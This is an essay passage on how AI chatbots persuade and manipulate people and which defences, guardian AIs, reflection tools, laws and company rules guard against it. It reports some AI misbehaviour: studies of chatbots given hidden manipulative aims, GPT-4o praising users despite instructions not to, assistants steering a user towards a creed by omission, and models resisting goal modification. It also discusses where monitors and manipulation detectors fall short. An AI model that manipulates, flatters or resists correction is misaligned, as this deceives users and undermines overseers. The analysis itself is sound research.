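Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), chatbots tried to change the views of about 3,200 Americans on housing and other political issues. Some participants first read that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that it may present only one side of an issue. This warning helped protect them from being persuaded. Telling them which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further benefit.

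Other researchers warned people during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a hidden and harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw tags on manipulative replies and could read an explanation of each tactic. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested an animated dog that monitored 150 people's conversations with an AI about planning a trip and preparing a presentation. For some, it gave an alert when it detected flattery, a push towards a particular brand or another manipulative pattern. Others had a briefing about such patterns beforehand.

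| Defence | Trial | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming an AI as the author | *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | Views moved by about 10 points | No significant difference |
| Warning before the conversation | Orchinik and Rand | Views moved by about 8 points | About half as much movement |
| Tags on manipulative replies | *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Beliefs moved by 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
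| Alerts during the conversation | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations | 53.7% |
| Briefing before the conversation | Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 71.7%, as above | No significant difference |

The tags had the largest effect, but they were based on the tactic the manipulative AI had to plan before each reply, which nobody would know outside an experiment. When two researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. So people can resist manipulation when it is reliably pointed out, but there is still no reliable way to detect it.

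The dog used a real detector, and its alerts had a smaller effect. The size of that effect is also uncertain because the trial split only 150 people among five groups. The alerts changed what people did but didn't make them better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole trial, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative replies. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering ones, even though flattery got the most compliance of any pattern, at 77%. Users would therefore find it particularly hard to catch an assistant that influenced them mainly through praise.

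*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recommends preparing people further in advance. It builds on the psychologist William McGuire, who argued in 1961 that exposure to a weak version of an argument helps people resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine protects against a disease. In one field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating. A 2010 review of many studies found that this kind of training also protects people against arguments it didn't cover.

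However, inoculation may not make people better at judging what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at telling truth from falsehood unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Sects also use McGuire's method when they warn members that critics will come and teach them a weak version of what the critics will say. A warning that halves the effect of a dishonest argument might also halve the effect of a good one. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't test the warning on helpful persuasion, such as conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories. A fairer lesson would teach people to recognise a trick no matter who uses it, including their own teacher.

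### Who guards the guardian?

A guardian AI would filter or check messages for people, whereas warnings leave them to judge each message themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest requiring people to use a guardian AI or another special interface when they deal with extremely persuasive systems. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), Gwern, a writer on AI, describes a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to handle scams, so she had her daughter screen everything. Gwern fears that the rest of us will soon be in the great-aunt's position, and proposes a personal AI that imitates its user's values and screens messages for fraud and propaganda.

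Relying on a daughter works when she is honest and other relatives would notice if she weren't. A guardian AI could have more power than the daughter, with fewer people watching it. It would choose what its user hears, which is how the assistant in the first case led the user to his creed. Commenters on *Guardian Angels* objected that criminals could hack a guardian AI's servers, that the AI might flatter its user, and that its values might be wrong.

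A second guardian AI could check the first, but then somebody would have to check the second. Adding guardians helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of manipulative messages and their mistakes are independent, two together miss 1%. But if the same company trained both, and 8% of messages fool every AI it makes, the two together miss slightly more than 8%, and adding more of that company's guardians can't bring the rate below 8%.

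People could therefore choose guardians from rival makers, but they would also need some reason to trust the makers. Bostrom and Shulman describe how this might work without everyone learning to inspect code. Each person relies on an authority that can verify whether an AI is honest. If AIs verified by different authorities agree, people on all sides have a reason to believe them. The chain of guardians then ends with human experts, whom people already rely on to check medicines and bridges. This would work badly for the user, because by now he mostly trusts people his assistant approves of.

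A special interface might require less trust because it could do less. For example, it could limit every chatbot to the pace of a human debater without having to decide which arguments were honest. In the experiment described earlier, this limit removed much of the AI's advantage.

A guardian may also have to choose between its user's conflicting wishes. One commenter imagined a person with growing doubts about a faith who at first wants help staying and later wants help leaving. A guardian that had copied the believer's values after her procedure would be following her wishes if it blocked her brother's letters.

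#### Telling good philosophy from persuasive philosophy

Dai has asked how anyone could train an AI to distinguish correct philosophy that happens to be persuasive from philosophy optimised to persuade. Training an AI to detect fraud is easier because investigators can check facts, such as whether a rival bidder claimed by an estate agent exists. There is no comparable check on whether an argument about duty is sound, so developers don't have a reliable set of right answers to train the AI on.

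Another researcher replied that the AI might not need to decide. It could tell its user that a letter looked one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read it. Dai answered that the AI could say this about almost any letter, since bad counterarguments persuade people too. For the same reason, the user couldn't safely read the counterarguments her own AI found. Her friends might also stop sending her arguments, fearing that her AI would talk her into the opposite view.

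Dai's objections are good, but a guardian might learn something from an argument's source. If one in 1,000 bad arguments could fool a careful reader, a friend who sends the first argument that occurs to him is unlikely to have found one of them, while a company that tests 10,000 bad arguments will find about ten. It would therefore help the guardian to know how many arguments the sender had tried, although the sender might lie. The guardian could also restate an argument in dull prose to see if it was still convincing. This would expose a trick of wording or timing but could miss a subtle fallacy, so it doesn't fully answer Dai's question.

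### Holding back the most persuasive AI

Bostrom and Shulman would restrict the release of extremely persuasive AI until people had more precise defences. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes suggests not building systems that are too persuasive, forbidding customers to use AI for manipulation, and limiting how long people spend with it. A developer could test a new model on volunteers, as drug companies do, and withhold it if it changed their views too much. This would mainly prevent an AI from becoming the source a person trusts most.

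A limit on how persuasive an AI may be would be hard to set. An AI that explains vaccines well may change people's views a great deal, as do AIs that weaken belief in conspiracy theories. A nine-minute test would miss an assistant that needed two years to change someone's mind. A sect could train an open-source model to do what the large companies had agreed not to sell, and a government might exempt its own propaganda. Restrictions would still delay the technology, which would be valuable if researchers used the time to develop better detectors.

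Digital minds would also need protection from theft, since a thief could test arguments on a stolen copy. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want computer security to improve as the stakes rise.

### Honest AI

In 2021, the AI researcher Owain Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people. Because it is hard to tell whether an AI intends to deceive, they would require it to avoid "negligent falsehoods", false statements that it should have recognised as too likely to be false. Institutions would check AI systems before and after release. Barnes supported such a norm and preferred it to training AI on a particular set of values.

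A truthfulness standard would rule out invented evidence, but it would not stop an assistant that persuades people without lying. Somebody also has to decide what counts as true. Barnes complains that fact-checking on social media led to the removal of posts suggesting that Covid came from a laboratory, and fears that even a careful effort to ensure truthfulness would lock in existing biases.

Barnes also advises developers not to train AI on customers' immediate reactions, because that rewards it for agreeing with them. For systems that recommend things to read or watch, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) suggests asking people a few days later whether the material was worthwhile. This would probably catch a lot of clickbait, since people often regret clicking on it. But people whose creed forbids doubt will still be grateful a week later for material that supports it. To detect this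 problem, a developer would have to measure something else, such as whether users still read opposing views.

### Separating deliberation from competition

Even with honest AI, people would still have reasons to close their minds if doubt kept losing them money, votes or allies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed separating deliberation, which includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, from competition, such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that AI will speed up competition and push people to adopt whatever ideologies help them win.

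Christiano describes two rivals, Alice and Bob, who haven't worked out what they want. They could agree to stop competing until they have, but they would have to halt even economic projects that might give one of them an advantage later. Or they could compete now and deliberate afterwards, but years of competing would change them both.

AI that reliably did what its users wanted could give Alice and Bob another option. Their AIs would earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe while they took as long as they liked to think. Once Alice knew what mattered to her, she would tell her AI to use her wealth and influence for that, and she would never have to adopt a belief because it helped her win.

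Judges who can't lose their jobs over an unpopular ruling already have some of this protection. Extending it to everyone would weaken the contest among party members to look loyal, because a member whose AI provided for him and kept him safe could risk looking like a doubter.

Christiano himself doubts that separating deliberation from competition would work for persuasion, which is part of both. Alice and Bob need to talk, since each knows things the other doesn't. But each can also use the conversation to influence the other, by leaving things out or playing on fears. This gives each a motive to become smarter quickly, even if they would rather do so slowly.

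Two parties could deliberate separately for a very long time and then meet again, but they wouldn't learn from each other while apart, and either might return intending to deceive the other. Christiano suggests that they might agree early on not to manipulate each other, or share details of their histories when they reunite. He expects the result to be messy and wishes he had a better answer.

A reader raised the related worry that small groups whose members trust one another could still deliberate, but mistrust between groups would stop them from sharing what they learned. If ten communities each discovered a different mistake in the morality they all shared, each could correct all ten by listening to the others, but only one by itself. Christiano agreed that the line between deliberation and competition isn't clear for groups.

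Separation would also remove a check on bad thinking. In another of Christiano's examples, Alice decides she never wants to think seriously about how to use her resources, and Bob's community reasons so badly that it reaches insane conclusions. Both would normally fall behind people who thought more carefully, but with capable AIs looking after them, they could keep their wealth indefinitely. A community with closed values would have the same protection. Christiano still favours the idea overall, and would keep safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live. Separation will remain untested until people have AI they can trust to fight their wars.

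### Tools that help people reflect

Reflection tools try to make people better at examining their own values, whereas the other safeguards mostly try to keep bad influences out. Forethought sketches an AI coach that lets its user do most of the talking, asks questions, and pushes back where that might help. It also describes a "guardian angel" that interrupts people who are about to do something they may regret, such as sending an angry email. Forethought acknowledges that similar tools could manipulate people. It also expects that many of the people who would benefit most will be too fixed in their beliefs to start using reflection tools.

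*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a coach could help. Some of the study's 1,173 American participants spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they thought about a policy, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The participants then discussed the policy in groups of three.

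Groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions than groups given either alternative, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed. The same AI model that had asked the questions also scored the discussions, so the scores might have been biased towards people who had picked up its style. Comparisons with another AI model and with human readers supported its scores.

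People who had talked to the AI also reported more empathy for their opponents. They tended to change their opinions before the group discussion, while the others tended to change theirs afterwards. Being able to rethink in private might help someone whose community punishes doubt.

A longer trial gives reasons for caution. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a career-planning programme in which people reflected for four days, either with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in a journal. In the larger of its two studies, those who used the AI ended up slightly less committed to their plans and more doubtful. The AI was instructed to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it praised them in half its turns and almost never challenged them. It did keep to its limit on reply length, which is much easier to check.

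The people whom the AI pressed most often for a decision ended up the most doubtful. Nepal and colleagues consider the pressure the most likely cause, though this result doesn't prove it. Some extra doubt might be good for a person with closed values, but doubt that came from nagging would be little evidence that the person had reflected.

A written list of questions may help people reflect about as well as an AI coach does. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), an AI coach and a questionnaire gave people a similar sense of structured reflection, and the coach's extra benefit seemed to come from making them feel accountable. Feeling accountable to an AI is useful for someone who wants to exercise more, but it would be dangerous if the AI were promoting a creed.

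Thinking aloud with an AI can also change what people care about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner", and the rest read a fixed AI-written answer. The conversations temporarily shifted people's stated values towards a more personal focus. A written list of questions can also be biased, but critics can read all of it in advance.

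### Filters that seal a community in

Many defences against manipulation can also protect a closed value from honest criticism. A guardian that blocks a recruiter's messages can also block a sister's. A community can even cut itself off without anyone wanting it to.

Suppose that hearing from an honest outsider is worth 10 to the members of a group, because they may learn something, and that hearing from a manipulator is worth −2. They can't tell the two apart. If 30% of outsiders are honest, listening is worth 1.6 on average, so they listen. If cheap AI adds so many manipulators that only 10% of outsiders are honest, listening is worth −0.8 on average, so they stop listening to all outsiders, including the honest ones.

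An imperfect filter could still restore the conversation. If it blocked 80% of the manipulators and 20% of the honest outsiders, about 31% of those who got through would be honest, enough to make listening worthwhile again. But the group could instead install a filter that blocked any criticism of its creed, which would be simpler to build and might make members feel just as safe.

Outsiders could test whether a group's filter blocks dishonest methods or only opposing views by sending the group the same dishonest trick twice, once in favour of its creed and once against it. A filter that blocks dishonest methods would stop both. Members could also ask to see a random sample of what the filter had blocked each month, or set it to switch off for a week every year before they decided whether to renew it.

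A gentler approach than blocking messages is to add comments to them. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes "community notes for everything", which would attach notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet. Notes protect people less than blocking does, but readers can still see the original and judge whether the note is fair.

These checks depend on members who want to use them. In the third case, the child's parents would choose the filter and sincerely believe it protects her. An aunt who had left the community might help the child more than any AI coach, if the filter let the aunt's messages through.

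## What do laws and company rules protect now?

No law requires the community's filter to let the aunt's messages through. Some laws limit how governments and companies may influence people, and the largest AI companies have written rules for their own products. But most of these laws and rules exist to prevent other harms, such as suicide, fraud or leaks of brain data. To test whether they also protect value reflection, suppose that the user of the AI assistant keeps his job, savings, health and marriage, and loses only his willingness to question the creed.

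### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 states, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. A state may sometimes restrict how people express their beliefs, for example to protect public order, but it may never interfere with what they think, even in an emergency. The article also forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice.

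Courts have hardly ever applied this right. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly, was the first thorough attempt within the UN to define what it covers. Ahmed Shaheed, an independent expert who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, found that more than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but that the Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, had almost always decided cases under other rights. The one possible exception concerned Kang Yong-joo, a South Korean prisoner who spent 13 years in solitary confinement under an "ideology conversion system" because he would not renounce the communist views the state attributed to him. In 2003, the Committee found that South Korea had violated Article 18.

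The Covenant's ban on coercion probably wouldn't help the user, because nobody threatened him and the Covenant's drafters said the ban should not apply to moral or intellectual persuasion.

Shaheed describes two other ways of altering thoughts that might violate the right. One is modification, which means changing a person's brain chemistry or brain function without free and informed consent. The other is manipulation, which works through a person's psychology. To recognise manipulation, he suggests asking these questions:

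- Did the person freely consent, knowing what was involved?
- Would a reasonable person have been aware of the influence?
- Did the influencer use greater power to promote one narrative and exclude others, and could the person easily change or challenge this?
- Did the influencer intend or cause harm?

The user's case looks bad on the first three. Shaheed reports that commentators disagree about the fourth, harm. Some think manipulation requires it. Others think harm only makes manipulation worse, and that influence which undermines someone's rational decision-making can violate the right to freedom of thought even if it leads to something good. If the second group is right, the right protects the user even though he has suffered no other harm.

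The user would still find it hard to convince a court. Shaheed's report is not binding, and the Covenant binds states, so he would have to argue that his government had failed to protect him from a company. International law also doesn't define "thought". Shaheed cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany, who distinguishes thoughts, which have rich content, from emotions, inclinations and preferences. On that definition, someone could change what a person cares about without changing his thoughts. The user's belief that doubt is a moral failing has content, so he might win on that point even if the rest of his new values didn't count as thoughts.

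A government can sometimes justify restricting free speech, but it can never justify violating freedom of thought. This may make judges cautious about extending the right, and it gives them a reason to define manipulation narrowly. If a court decided that a letter nudging people to register as organ donors was manipulation, for example, the government would have to stop sending it, however many lives it saved.

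### Proposed rights over one's own mind

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) that criminal law protects people's bodies much better than their minds. They proposed a human right to mental self-determination, with criminal penalties for serious violations. They would treat direct interventions in the brain more strictly than influences that reach people through their senses, because people usually have some control over how they respond to what they see and hear. The user's assistant influenced him only through what he read, so it would be one of the harder cases for this proposal.

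Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) defends "cognitive liberty", a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Farahany would protect it mostly by interpreting existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought more broadly. Other people use the term for a right to alter one's own thoughts. According to Shaheed, some of them argue that bans on mind-altering drugs amount to censorship. Cognitive liberty might therefore protect the user from the company, but it would also give the believer a strong argument for being allowed her procedure.

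Critics object that such rights are vague or duplicate existing ones. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, already protects "mental integrity". Bublitz himself made a similar complaint in 2022 about a popular list of "neurorights", new human rights meant to address brain technology. The objection is fair, since a new right would start with even fewer court rulings than freedom of thought has. But courts have not yet decided whether mental integrity includes freedom from manipulation, so the existing protection may be weak. A law that listed specific practices, with examples, would probably help more than another abstract right.

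### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act contains such a law. Article 5 has prohibited certain kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
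- This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. On this reading, the assistant probably meets the first three conditions. It doesn't matter whether anyone at the company meant to manipulate him, because an AI can learn manipulative techniques in training. The Commission's reading of the ban also covers interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. The guidelines add that, in consumer law, accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way, which would help a case against an assistant that never lies. The company's best defence would be that the manipulation was incidental and that it had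 taken proper precautions.

The fourth condition is the obstacle, because the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and the user has suffered none of these in the ordinary sense. The Commission does say that long-lasting or irreversible harm will usually be significant, which would fit closed values very well. But how long the loss lasts matters only if it counts as a harm.

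In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. They feel some stress and discomfort while they quit, but their health improves, so the Commission considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm and the ban doesn't apply. A company could make the same argument for a chatbot that subliminally steered its users towards a creed, if the creed made them calmer and more punctual.

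A lawyer for the user could reply that losing the ability to reconsider one's values is itself a psychological harm. This argument has some support, since the Commission describes the purpose of the ban as protecting individual autonomy. But the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The argument would probably fail if the user was otherwise thriving.

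There is good reason to require harm, because without that condition officials would have to decide which attempts to change people's minds were acceptable, and a government could use that power against its critics. The gap in protection may also be smaller than it looks. People who join a demanding creed often give it money, stop taking medicine or break with their families, and any of these could count as the required harm. But by then they may have held closed values for years.

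France has a law aimed more directly at sects, and it has the same gap. Since May 2024, it has been a crime there to place or keep someone in a state of psychological subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques likely to impair their judgement. The law applies only if the subjection seriously damages the person's health or leads them to do something gravely harmful to themselves.

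EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it protects only the decisions people make as customers. If the assistant had misled the user into renewing his subscription, a consumer authority could act on that, but it would have no power over the creed.

#### Enforcement so far

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers left the wording of the ban on manipulation unchanged when they revised the Act this July. They also added two bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

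Enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points, seven months after the deadline for naming them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

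Regulators have started with other problems. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, about copyright and the security of advanced models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that in December the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs. So nobody yet knows how a regulator would treat a case like the user's.

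Under the complaints procedure, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, whether or not the AI affected them. This helps in cases of closed values, because the user's brother could complain even though the user never would.

Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The user already knew this, and in the experiment described earlier, labels naming an AI as the author did little to reduce persuasion.

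#### Manipulation on a large scale

The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

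The code's definition of this risk includes the strategic distortion of people's beliefs, particularly through influence that builds up over a conversation and that people can't detect. The definition doesn't require each person to suffer a separate injury, so it comes closer to covering the user's case than Article 5 does. But it applies only when the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. If the assistant had converted only this user, the developer wouldn't have to treat that as a systemic risk, and the user would have to rely on Article 5.

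### Brain data and the brain itself

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case about a headset that records electrical activity in the brain. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, had bought the headset from the American company Emotiv. The company kept his recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

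This was a victory for privacy, but the headset only recorded Girardi's brain activity. The amendment's wording is broad enough to cover a device that changed someone's values. It is much less certain that a court would apply it to a text-only assistant, since everything a person reads affects their brain activity.

American states have concentrated on data. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws vary in what they count as neural data, but they all regulate what companies do with it, for example by requiring consent or letting people limit its use. If a headset made its wearer more devout every night and stored no recordings, selling it might break laws on medical devices, but the company would have no neural data for these state laws to regulate.

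Protecting data helps protect minds indirectly. A company that can't keep recordings of a man's brain will find it harder to learn which messages calm his doubts. The assistant didn't need brain recordings, though, because the user told it about his friends and his bad days.

Since 2022, EU product-safety law has put devices that stimulate the brain through the skull for non-medical purposes in its highest risk class, so manufacturers must show that they are safe. This requirement covers injury and side effects, so a device that safely and reliably did what a religious customer asked would have a good chance of passing.

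In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers mental privacy, freedom of thought and the risk of manipulation through brain devices, and it advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes. It comes closer than the American laws to protecting the mind itself, but it is not binding, so governments would have to write its principles into their own laws before anyone could rely on them in court.

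### Companion chatbots

New York and California have the first American laws written specifically for AI companions. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell people at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that the companion is not human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding when someone talks about suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires companies to say that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. California's law also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

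These laws deal with deception about what the companion is and with the worst outcomes of using it. They don't limit which opinions it may encourage or whether it may discourage someone from seeing friends. An earlier version of California's bill would have stopped companions from rewarding people at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep gamblers playing, but legislators took that part out. It would have been the closest thing in either law to a rule against manipulation, although it dealt with how long people keep talking and didn't cover what they come to believe.

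Break reminders could help someone whose views are drifting, if he used the break to call a friend. But the user in the first case might not get any reminders, because he is an adult and mostly asks his assistant about taxes and letters. Even if he did, he wouldn't learn from a break what the assistant had left out.

### What AI companies promise

AI companies have two kinds of rules. Safety frameworks commit a company to measuring what its models can do and adding protections if the models become too dangerous. Behaviour guidelines describe how the company wants its models to treat people.

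#### Safety frameworks

In the December 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would have reached the highest level of persuasion risk if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interests. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced this list with biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

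*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, objects that persuasion is no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks that need more research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was milder, suggesting to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

The objection seems right about what the change removes. The guidelines for behaviour forbid a model from manipulating people, but the old framework would also have required measuring how well it could do so if a customer got round them. The new framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could leave a whole country unwilling to reconsider its values without causing either.

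Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still covers manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interacting with them, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. To see how close its models are to it, Google DeepMind (2026) measures how well they manipulate people and how readily they try. It compares people's attitudes before and after a conversation with a model and observes what people do next. Like most persuasion research, these tests would not detect whether people had become less willing to reconsider their views.

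The threshold also covers only people misusing a model, so it wouldn't apply to an assistant that drifted into promoting a creed by itself. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for a propaganda campaign, which journalists can expose and voters can learn to ignore, but less reassuring if people stop being willing to reconsider their values, since society's defences depend on people who will still listen.

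#### Guidelines for behaviour

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views. Anthropic suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it talks about, but may not use it to manipulate customers against the customers' own interests.

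OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company last revised substantially in late 2025, forbids a model from steering users to serve an agenda of its own. Under the Spec, steering includes leaving out relevant facts and emphasising only some viewpoints. Models also should not flatter people, and should support their relationships with family and friends instead of encouraging them to depend on an AI.

Both documents would forbid what the assistant did to the user, even if it had caused him no other harm. OpenAI's document covers the truthful assistant's method more specifically because it names selective omission. The method would probably fail Anthropic's test too, since telling the user how the assistant was choosing his articles would almost certainly have put him off.

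But no regulator enforces these documents directly, and a company can rewrite them at any time. A consumer agency might treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it found out. Models also don't always follow instructions, as when GPT-4o kept praising people in the career-planning trial. And the guidelines apply only to the companies' own models, so a sect that trained an open-source model could write guidelines that called doubt a sin.

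### Where the three cases fall

The table shows whether each rule would protect the three people if they suffered no harm beyond the closing of their values.

| Rule | User | Believer | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought, as Shaheed interprets it | Possibly, through a duty on his government | No, because she consents | Rarely, because parents may teach their faith |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Probably not | No | No |
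| Chile's constitutional amendment | Untested | Untested | Very unlikely |
| American neural-data laws | No | Only her data | No |
| New York and California companion laws | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, if the model follows them | Not against the procedure | Only in her conversations with their models |

#### The believer

The law mostly relies on consent to separate acceptable changes to a mind from unacceptable ones. In Shaheed's report, changing someone's brain function can be a violation only if they haven't freely agreed to it. The European Commission likewise accepts subliminal language lessons if the learner understands and chooses them. The believer consents about as fully as anyone can, so these rules let her go ahead.

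When people regret consenting to something, the law's usual remedy is to let them withdraw their consent. The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine lets patients do this at any time, and EU data law gives people the same right over their personal data. The believer would keep both rights after her procedure, but they would be useless to her because she would not want to withdraw.

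The Covenant forbids slavery even when a person consents to it, but has no similar rule against giving up the ability to reconsider one's values. That may be because nobody could reliably remove this ability when states drafted the treaty in the 1950s and 1960s. A clinic that offered to remove it would need to satisfy medical regulators, and consumer law would forbid it to mislead the patient about the risks. If the clinic told the truth and did the operation well, it might face no other legal obstacle.

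#### The child

Human-rights law protects parents' right to teach their children as well as children's freedom of thought. The Covenant requires states to respect the liberty of parents to give their children a religious and moral education that fits their own convictions. The Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children freedom of thought, with parents guiding them in ways that suit their growing abilities. Shaheed suggests that it may make sense to require proof of harm before finding that a parent has manipulated a child, but not before finding that a company has.

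States often can't be relied on to protect people's freedom to reflect on their values. Shaheed reports that in at least 32 states, religious or ideological instruction is compulsory in all or most state-funded schools, with no secular alternative. He also mentions a report that Qatar makes it a crime to cast doubt on Islamic teaching. Under such rules, a child whose parents want her to question everything could come into conflict with her school and the police.

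The threat of losing her family does the most to keep the child in the creed, but the law rarely treats that threat as coercion. In 2021, a court in Ghent fined the Belgian Jehovah's Witnesses €96,000 for shunning former members, which it considered incitement to discrimination and hatred. An appeal court acquitted them the next year. The acquittal is understandable, because a law that forced a mother to have her daughter to dinner would seriously interfere with the mother's freedom. A state could do more by making it easier to leave, for example by providing housing and schooling for young people whose families have cut them off.

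If the community began using AI tutors, other rules would apply. The UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged governments to prohibit digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought. Article 5 of the AI Act also forbids AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities, but again only where significant harm is likely. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so it mostly wouldn't cover parents who used such a tutor at home, but it would cover the company that made it. A harmful lesson that a parent could legally teach might therefore be illegal if an AI tutor taught it.

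#### Digital minds

If the believer were a digital mind, even these limited protections might not apply, because human-rights treaties protect human beings. The law would probably treat an edit to her loyalties as a change to software, so the computer's owner could make it without asking her.

The European Commission's code lists an AI model's harmful resistance to having its goals modified as a possible source of danger. That is sensible for present systems, because their developers need to be able to correct mistakes. But if lawmakers recognised some digital minds as persons, they would have to specify when correcting one becomes the kind of modification that Shaheed thinks may violate a human being's freedom of thought.
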